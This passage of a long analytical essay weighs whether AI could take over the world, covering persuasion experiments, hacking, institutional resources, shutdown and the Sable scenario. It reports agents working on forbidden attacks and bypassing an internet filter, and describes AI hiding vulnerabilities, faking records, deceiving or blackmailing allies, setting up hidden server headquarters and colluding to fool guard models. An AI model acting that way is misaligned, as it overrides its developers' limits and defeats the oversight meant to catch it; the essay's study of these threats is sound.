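This example assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and a defender who searches first will have fixed most of what the attacker would have found. Defenders can often go first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems.

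Defenders with money and current software may therefore gain as much from AI as attackers do. Owners of neglected systems probably won't, and an AI looking for computers to take over could start with those systems. Defence by AI also works only if the AI reports every weakness it finds, and a model could leave out a few to keep a way into the network.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, several of them from AISI and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

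In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of several AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

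| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment, which did slightly better there than overall.)

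The human debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in most of the groups could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, nobody in the first two experiments matched the AI average.

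The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the false ones worked about as well.

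So these experiments show that AI can produce more material than a good debater in the time available, not that it understands people better. A party headquarters could narrow the gap by giving its staff prepared answers to paste in, which the experiment did not allow, or it could use the AI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences are hard to predict. Power could go to whoever has the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which could decide what positions a model will argue for. But if persuasive AI became cheap and widely available, it could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

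The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

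### Campaigns, time and suspicion

The AI's average shift of about 13 points would be enormous for a political campaign. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. But people change their minds about policy proposals more easily than about candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still several times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements.

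Most of the change also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Regular conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has tested this over such a period.

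A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and the participants in these experiments were paid to do so. If 2 per cent of an electorate had such a conversation, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point at first, and 0.04 points of that shift would remain some months later. The companies that run general-purpose chatbots don't have to recruit people, because hundreds of millions already use their chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics.

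Propaganda ministries have relied more on controlling what people hear than on winning arguments. Even with that control, much depends on the audience. A 2015 study of German radio by Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already common, and could backfire where it wasn't. An AI that could only send messages could not silence the other side as a ministry can.

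It is less clear how AI would do with people who expect manipulation, such as the engineers who guard it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive, but a label is a much weaker warning than being told that the writer wants to deceive you. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky tried something closer to the real situation by playing an AI locked in a computer. Volunteers who were sure they would refuse had to decide in a text conversation whether to let it out. He won three of five games, but lost two of the three in which larger sums of money were at stake. Five games with unpublished transcripts prove little, but they suggest that people who expect manipulation can still sometimes be persuaded.

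### The prediction about persuasion

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI has since probably matched the best human forecasters on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

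*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. Its evidence on persuasion includes an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually beat people in one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides and a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. The debates don't test the prediction about persuasion, because nobody in them had to act against their own interests. The suicides are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but it is hard to know how much chatbots contributed to them. The suicides also don't show how chatbots compare with trained people, and cult leaders have led far larger groups to their deaths.

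The results from Hackenburg and colleagues are much better evidence, but they don't settle the matter. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and although donating part of a £1 bonus costs them a little money, many are glad to give to a children's charity. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay of May 2026 came out a few weeks before the first version of the study, so it doesn't respond to these results. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that their prediction was about harmful requests, and that earlier research has found no reliable link between an AI's effect on opinions and its effect on behaviour.

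The prediction as worded still stands, but it is less believable than it was in 2025, because the study removes one reason for it, the idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. Takeover would depend on the kind of request that no study has tested, such as asking an engineer to switch off a safeguard or a colonel to ignore an order.

### After the attack or the argument

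Getting into a network or winning an argument gives an AI power only if it can keep what it gained. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. Although the hackers had succeeded inside the network, they had no control over the grid's engineers, who went to the substations, operated the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

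Some successes last longer. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI, and the country can spend the money on things it keeps. Yet North Korea is still poor and isolated after years of such thefts. An election can also turn a brief change of opinion into several years in office. For an AI, the most lasting result of one successful attack might be a copy of itself on computers its developers don't control, because they couldn't stop that copy by shutting down their own machines. The copy would still need someone to supply those computers with power and not check closely what they were doing.

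Money raises a similar difficulty. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading shares, and another replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than allow it. Wealth on this scale exists mostly as records that other people agree to honour, so governments could cancel an AI's fortune if it won the money too openly.

The guide also quotes a more general objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, and compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire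 clever people and that an AI could do the same. This is a reasonable reply to Davis if the AI can pay people and nobody stops them from working for it.

An AI could also influence officials through the advice they ask it for. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. An official who asks a model for advice every day gives it the repeated contact that the persuasion experiments lacked, and is probably less suspicious of it than of a lobbyist. The model could slant its advice a little at a time. But it would lose this influence if officials stopped asking, and another adviser, human or AI, could expose the slant.

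## Resources, permission and opponents who also have AI

An AI might think faster than any government and break into most of the networks it attacked, but still have no bank account, building or soldiers of its own. Institutions already have these resources. Whether an AI's advantages would be enough for takeover depends on how it could get such resources and who would try to stop it.

### What institutions hold

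| Resource | How institutions get it | How an AI might get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes, sales, loans | Trading, theft, or business through a human partner | Its owner receives what it earns |
| Legal standing | A charter or constitution | A company that people run on its behalf | Courts don't accept an AI as an owner or a party to a contract |
| Computers | Buying or renting them | Its developer's machines, or rented or hacked ones | Their owner can switch them off |
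| Energy | Contracts with suppliers | Whoever owns its computers pays the bill | People run the power stations |
| Labour | Employees and conscripts | Copies for desk work, people or robots for the rest | Robots can't yet replace most manual workers |
| Weapons | Armies and police forces | Automated weapons, or an allied government | Soldiers hold most weapons |
| Public acceptance | Elections, custom or fear | Persuasion, or making itself useful | People may refuse to obey a machine |

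These resources depend on each other. If a government loses public acceptance, people may soon stop paying taxes and soldiers may refuse to leave their barracks. An AI depends most on its computers, because without them it can't use its other resources. It could do without public acceptance if it had enough robots to run the power stations and make new chips, but today both jobs need large numbers of skilled people.

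### How much intelligence buys

Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Grace points out that an AI may have little of these, and that the takeover argument assumes its intelligence will eventually outweigh them. She splits this assumption into two claims about an imaginary pair, Charlotte and David. The first is that if Charlotte controls more than David today, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, she will gain on David even if he starts with more of everything else. Grace knows of no good reason to believe either. The takeover argument needs the second claim, because humans start with nearly everything, so the first would favour them.

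Differences in intelligence between people seem to have modest effects. Grace very roughly estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. That is 11 to 33 per cent of what a typical full-time American worker earned in 2022. Elected politicians are apparently a little more intelligent than the people they represent, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also notices that many people who become rich and famous through their minds are writers, actors or comedians, who display their intelligence. Engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, seldom become famous.

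One reader replied that studies rarely cover people with IQs above 130, and that the very highest earners are probably in that range. A Swedish study by Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) suggests otherwise. It compared the test scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages and found that ability stopped rising with pay above roughly €60,000 a year. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

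All this evidence comes from comparing people with each other, and an AI might differ from people by much more. Grace answers that human differences are already large. The best chess players are rated about 2,000 points above the worst. But skill alone decides chess, and a player with a lead of only 400 points can expect to score about 91 per cent. Income and political office depend on many other things, so Grace's evidence is good for an AI that has to compete for them. It is weaker for an AI that can choose contests closer to chess, such as breaking into a badly defended network.

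The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, but if it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it.

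Patel adds that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. A person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, but a country's average score correlates strongly with how well the country does. The national figures are hard to interpret, because rich countries can also afford the schools and nutrition that raise test scores. But if he is right about groups, the sceptical case is weaker, because a large population of AI copies is more like a country than a person.

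### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do if it gets the chance, from its power, which is how much it can change the world around it. A model that could run a national electricity grid perfectly has no power over the grid until an operator connects the model to it.

In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the system, and should be, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Organisations can be slow to adopt even technology they badly need. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the middle of the last century, although the consequences of not modernising it are plain. The two also argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not while it is being developed,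 so there are many opportunities to intervene. They think it doesn't look particularly hard to keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals.

The distinction is sound, and a takeover argument that considers only capability is incomplete. But the attack on Hugging Face undermines the claim about deployment. Most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased model, and they did their damage during a test. Giving a model any access to the internet could count as deployment, but then deployment starts inside the laboratory, where outsiders have far fewer opportunities to intervene.

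In another sceptical account, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AI will dissolve human institutions. They class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, as a way of reorganising relations among people. Each of these simplifies a world too complex for anyone to grasp. Market prices, for example, sum up what buyers and sellers know.

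The simplifications also create winners and losers. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor grain until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce new quarrels of this kind and leave many old ones in place.

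Their main example is the hope that a leader with millions of AI agents could do without officials and have every order carried out exactly. Much of what officials do is choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians, and no calculation could have shown that one balance was correct. Officials would also keep pursuing their own interests. Chinese leaders have judged provinces by statistics such as economic growth, and provincial officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders ask an AI for reports instead, the officials can manipulate the documents it reads.

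Farrell and Shalizi write mostly about bureaucracy, and say they aren't trying to predict the future. But if they are right, an AI that won control of the world would then find it extremely hard to govern. Governing would be easier for an AI that didn't care how well people lived, because it would have fewer aims to balance and might need only enough obedience to keep its computers running.

Their view of what AI is seems more doubtful. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), written with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they had already argued that discussing large models as intelligent agents is a mistake. But OpenAI's agents spent days working on an attack that their owner had forbidden, which a library or a market doesn't do. The comparison may explain how AI will change a ministry, but it doesn't rule out an AI acting against it.

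### Allies, property and shutdown

Karnofsky accepts that AI systems have no bodies and that people could turn off their servers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, and so about AI systems too.

These systems would most need what Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters, a place with servers that nobody else can shut down. Human allies could provide one. The AI systems might deceive or blackmail some of these allies and win over others by sincerely promising them better treatment once the AI was in charge. The allies would use money and inventions from the AI to rent servers and buy land, which would look to the authorities like ordinary human property. The AI systems could instead stay on a company's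 machines and fake the records so that they seemed to be working hard for the company. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters might in time become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes many of the same routes to power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He also mentions slower ones, such as making people more reliant on AI and weakening the institutions that might respond.

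Karnofsky suggests that a headquarters could house a huge population of AI systems in a small space, perhaps underground. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 chips could run 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per chip. At that rate, 10,000 workers would need about 700 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these would use about a megawatt of electricity, as much as 800 American homes. A rented warehouse could draw that much without looking suspicious. But 300 million workers, the number in Karnofsky's calculation, would need 20 million chips and about 28 gigawatts, which is not far below Britain's average demand. Epoch AI's estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in either direction, but it is hard to see how anyone could hide a population of that size, so a hidden headquarters would have to rely on something other than the number of its workers.

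The comparison with small countries is also too generous. Small countries have armies, treaties, allies and a recognised right to exist. A private compound full of servers has none of these unless a government decides to protect it, and that government could probably demand a lot in return.

Karnofsky doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few AI systems either, because most of the world's computers would then be available to any system that escaped. Such a system could hack into enough of them to make some copies of itself, recruit a few people, and grow from there. This is possible, but people who kept AI so scarce would presumably also watch for anyone running it without permission.

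### Access that pays

An AI might not have to take much of this by force or fraud. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would let these systems take part in important decisions, and the systems might come to operate robots and military drones. Systems that wanted to take over would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity. A few would get caught misbehaving, but he doubts this would make the world stop using AI.

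Farrell and Shalizi are sceptical about what AI can do for a bureaucracy, but they provide some evidence that institutions will give AI a role in their work. They report that a senior US defence official wants Pentagon staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. They also report that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to federal agencies, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and replace most of them. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but if officials act on such beliefs, then before an AI has shown that it can do the staff's work, an institution can lose the people who might have supervised it.

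Grace doubts that AI systems would gain much from being useful. Their owners would keep the proceeds, so a system could gain only by working its own aims into what it produced, for example by writing advertisements that sold the product and also slightly furthered those aims. Grace also thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody can be sure what they want. An employer may therefore prefer people with simpler tools when a job requires trust, even if the AI would probably do the job better.

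Her point about ownership is strong as long as owners can still tell what their systems are doing. Her point about trust looks weaker than it did when she wrote it in 2022. The software company that He and colleagues studied had good reason to distrust code written by AI, yet it let human review decline because its staff couldn't keep up.

Patel thinks that companies run by AI will outcompete other companies in the usual capitalist ways, and that this is more likely than one AI outwitting everybody. Nobody would seize anything if AI-run companies won this way, and people might still own them. An owner who disliked the result could dismiss the AI, but would then probably lose to competitors who had kept theirs. Governments could solve this problem by restricting all the companies at once, so it would count as a takeover only if people could no longer impose such restrictions.

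### A trial in a laboratory

An AI that depends on people for physical work is limited by what those people can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI can help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

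The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69 per cent of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

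So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The models they tested are more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

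The trial is some evidence that an AI attempting takeover couldn't turn whoever is willing to help it into a competent laboratory worker within eight weeks. An AI with money could avoid the problem by hiring trained staff, although they are more likely to recognise what they are making. It might also do better if it could watch its helpers work. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never showed it a picture.

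### OpenAI's pause

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models could use tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced the wider pause within about five days. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

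The pause shows that an owner can withdraw an AI's access, and may be willing to do so even at a high commercial cost. This counts against arguments that competition is too fierce for any company to stop. But OpenAI was well placed to pause because it controlled the computers and had noticed the problem, and nothing in the reports suggests that the models tried to prevent it. A stronger system might have hidden what it was doing, or copied itself elsewhere beforehand. One company's pause also doesn't stop anyone else's models.

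Karnofsky would probably not be very reassured. He expects some warning signs, but compares them with those before a civil war, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison is fair for systems that can already wait and coordinate, but it overlooks early warnings from weaker systems, which help companies and governments to the extent that they use the time to prepare.

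Shutting AI down may also become harder for economic reasons. A company that stops training a new model disappoints its investors. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI to operate, switching it off could harm people immediately, so officials would want much better evidence before ordering a shutdown. They could keep a shutdown feasible by requiring these organisations to practise working without AI, as some already practise for power cuts.

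### Opponents with the same tools

Grace calls human capability a moving target, because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools about as good as the agents, agents may never get far ahead of them. AI systems would then gain power slowly, and governments would have time to respond, for instance by subsidising human work.

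Grace thinks an agent could still have some advantages over a person with a tool. The tool might not exist, because it may be impossible to train such a system without also producing an agent. An agent also keeps the final goal in view at every step, while a tool handles each step separately. Using a tool also takes effort, so someone who can multiply in their head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. She expects this last advantage to matter mainly in small, quick decisions, since anyone making a large investment can spare a minute to find the calculator. The advantage would therefore be greatest in an attack that unfolds within minutes, which would consist largely of quick decisions.

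A reader objected that two AI systems would beat an AI working with a person, because the person would slow everything down. This is probably true of tasks that AI does better at every step. The AI and the person may win where people still contribute something, such as knowing a colleague well enough to tell that he is lying.

Opponents also need good enough AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, a system four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. This advantage is real but much smaller than takeover arguments usually assume. The gap could be larger in practice, because the most dangerous system might be unreleased and because opponents who have a good model might not have defences in place. Governments could narrow the gap by arranging access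 to the best closed models.

Defenders can use AI to protect networks, and also to look for a hostile AI's secret headquarters. A headquarters needs land, electricity, chips and money, all of which leave records. A government could have AI systems compare property registers, power bills and bank transfers, a job too large for its human investigators. The hostile AI would need to disguise a warehouse in all of these records, because a single discrepancy may be enough for an investigator to find it. The same surveillance could also help a government oppress its citizens.

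### AI systems as guards

Developers could also use AI systems to check one another. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways to get useful programming work from a model that might sabotage it. GPT-4 wrote the code, and in some methods GPT-3.5, an older model probably too weak to plan sabotage, checked it for hidden flaws. A few trusted people examined the most suspicious code.

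Suppose a plan requires five forbidden actions, and a guard notices each of them 80 per cent of the time. If the guard's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all five is about 0.03 per cent (0.2^5). If they share a blind spot, so that the guard misses either all of them or none, the chance is 20 per cent. If the guard is on the attacker's side, it will report nothing.

Karnofsky's main objection to relying on a balance of power is that it would not protect us if the AI systems had goals that differ from ours and were willing to work together. In that case, he thinks, the outcome would depend on the numbers and resources of all AI systems compared with those of humans. Many people expect that if lots of companies and governments have AI, no single system will be able to overpower the rest, and he considers this reasonable for most new military technologies.

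This conclusion follows if the AI systems side with each other, but Karnofsky assumes this without arguing for it in this essay. Two systems can both have goals that differ from ours without sharing the same goals. If one wants to fill the world with paperclips and the other with staples, each has reason to fear what the other will do once the humans are gone. Bostrom's human conspirators have the same problem. People could also offer a better deal to any system that exposed a plot.

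The Hugging Face attack gives Karnofsky some support, because two different models worked together and no agent alerted a human. But both models came from OpenAI, and nobody knows whether systems from rival companies would do the same when they had more to lose.

A developer can make collusion less likely by using another company's model or an older model as the guard. An older guard may be easier to trust, but it is more likely to miss a clever attack. The developer can also plant known sabotage and see whether the guard reports it. A colluding guard could pass this test by reporting the planted sabotage and not the real sabotage, but only if it could tell them apart.

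## A full assessment of one takeover argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on nearly all the capabilities discussed so far, so its argument is a good test of the whole procedure. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, divides their argument into three claims: a superintelligence built with today's methods will have goals people didn't intend, it will achieve those goals best without thriving humans, and it will be able to kill everyone even if people take reasonable precautions. The book's chapter "We'd Lose" defends the claim about capability, and three later chapters illustrate it with a story. As before, the assessment below takes the two claims about goals as given.

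### The scenario

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which remembers what it learns and reasons mostly in strings of numbers that people can't read. Sable develops aims of its own and hides them. According to Jakub Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody monitors it, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. People then turn to AI for cures, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* Sable improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

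Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events would go this way. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible plot to show how many options an escaped AI has. They think Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost immediately.

Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". Any AI that fits this definition already has some of the abilities in dispute. Sable, the AI in their story, doesn't fit it for most of the story, and has to escape, stay hidden and gain resources while it is much weaker. The story therefore needs support beyond the definition. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would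 defeat us, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks.

### The capabilities it relies on

At one point Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 chips, each producing 100 steps of reasoning a second. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the authors' comparison with a person. If each step is worth one English word, someone thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to do as much thinking.

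Most of those years come from the number of chips. Each chip thinks 30 times as fast as the person, so the person could do one chip's 16 hours of thinking in about a month. An organisation of 200,000 people, each working alone on a share, could also get through the fourteen thousand years in about a month. But they would then have to tell each other what they had found, whereas Sable's parts share memories directly. Current models can't share memories this way. In the video version, Sable is a set of separate copies that reason in words, and AI in Context thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

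The table applies the three questions to nine capabilities in the story, using the evidence from earlier sections on AI systems up to late 2026. For each capability, the last column lists, in order, one observation that would change the answer to each question.

| Capability | Nearest institution | Do institutions lack it? | Would the AI have it? | Would it be enough? | What would change each answer |
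|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | A trading firm with automated orders | Yes, where work needs human thought | Yes | No, physical work takes time | Institutions leave whole decisions to software; models prove slower than people at reaching correct results; a workable plan turns out to be nearly all thinking |
| Numbers | The largest employers and armies | No, but they grow more slowly | Yes, if it has the chips | No, copies do only desk work | An AI runs more workers than any state has; governments track every large group of chips; copies control capable robots |
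| Shared purpose and memory | A small, devoted sect | Yes, at large sizes | Partly | No, unity adds no other means | A state runs on obedient AI; copies stay loyal when their interests conflict; united copies hold something valuable against resistance |
| Concealment | An intelligence service | No | Partly | No, it only buys time | An AI fools investigators who catch skilled spies; monitors reliably catch deceptive models; developers stop monitoring |
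| Hacking | An intelligence service | No, but it needs many skilled staff | Yes, against weak defences | No, owners can cut the power | An AI breaks into networks that states can't; models fail once someone defends the network; a stolen copy survives attempts to shut it down |
| Influence over people | A party or propaganda ministry | No | Partly, since most changes of opinion fade | No, people may still refuse orders | An AI changes a nation's opinions where campaigns fail; guards who expect manipulation give in; soldiers obey an AI against their government |
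| Biological attack | A state weapons programme | No | Unclear | No, while the AI needs people to run its machines | An AI designs something no state could; trials with newer models give a clear result; robots can run power stations and chip factories |
| Self-improvement | An AI company | Yes, except through AI they own | Not yet without people | No, it works through other abilities | A company stays in control of an AI that redesigns itself; a model builds a better successor alone; research skill brings strategic skill with it |
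| Self-replicating factories | A state on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Yes | Unknown | Probably, if they work as described | A laboratory builds one; a detailed study shows what development would take; someone finds a defence |

The factories are the only capability that is beyond every institution and would probably be enough for takeover. They also have the least evidence behind them. Sable's other abilities mainly give it the time and equipment to develop the factories, so the argument depends heavily on whether it could develop them before people stopped it.

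Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes defining one technology concretely and fixing some assumptions about the AI, for example that each copy can replace a remote worker and needs one H100 chip. Someone could do this for Sable's factories, which would be more useful than another general argument about whether intelligence is powerful.

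Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, explains this with the same reasoning as Amdahl's formula. But they think an AI could reduce the waiting by finding answers in existing data, running many quick and unreliable tests in parallel, building faster equipment, or designing a device that works whichever of the AI's ten best guesses is true.

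These are real ways to save time, but the authors' examples suggest moderate savings. The Human Genome Project used better methods to map most of the genome in its last two years, yet it finished only two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan. In their other example, careful thinkers could accept general relativity before the eclipse of 1919 because it already explained Mercury's orbit. (They say the wait for new data was eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse.) Astronomers had measured that orbit for generations, whereas nobody has comparable data on a microscopic factory that hasn't been built.

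### Predicting defeat without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They distinguish hard calls from easy calls. If you play chess against the program Stockfish, predicting its moves is a hard call, but predicting that you will lose is an easy one. Similarly, nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a glass of water, but we can predict that an ice cube in it will melt.

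This reasoning is sound for chess. Stockfish has played a huge number of games under the same rules, so its rating measures how much stronger it is than a human opponent. The two sides start with equal forces and see the whole board, and neither can bring in new pieces. It would be a mistake to refuse to bet on Stockfish until you knew its moves, or to reject a takeover argument only because nobody could describe the winning plan.

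People have also measured how large a handicap a chess program can overcome. In 2014 Stockfish played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Nakamura had help from an older program, Rybka 3, in two games, and Stockfish started a pawn short in the other two. Stockfish won one game and drew the other in each pair. With an extra queen and plenty of time, a grandmaster should beat any program. The prediction therefore depends on how large the gap in skill is relative to the handicap.

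Nobody has measured the skill gap between AI and humans in a contest for control of the world, because no AI has competed in one. The AI's handicap would be far larger than a pawn, since humans start with the armies, the money and the power stations. The prediction also depends on skill affecting the outcome more than luck or hidden information, and on people being unable to end the contest early or get equally good AI to help them.

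A large enough gap in ability would overcome all this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 that meets a modern army. The result of that battle is easy to predict, but that is because we know what weapons each side has. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that someone who had a superintelligence as far above us as we are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors. An AI with that much ability and its own goals might have the same advantage, but this assumes the gap that has to be proved. The comparison with ants also supports takeover better than extinction, because imported fire ants have no say in what happens to the United States, but the country has failed for decades to get rid of them.

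### The critics and the authors' replies

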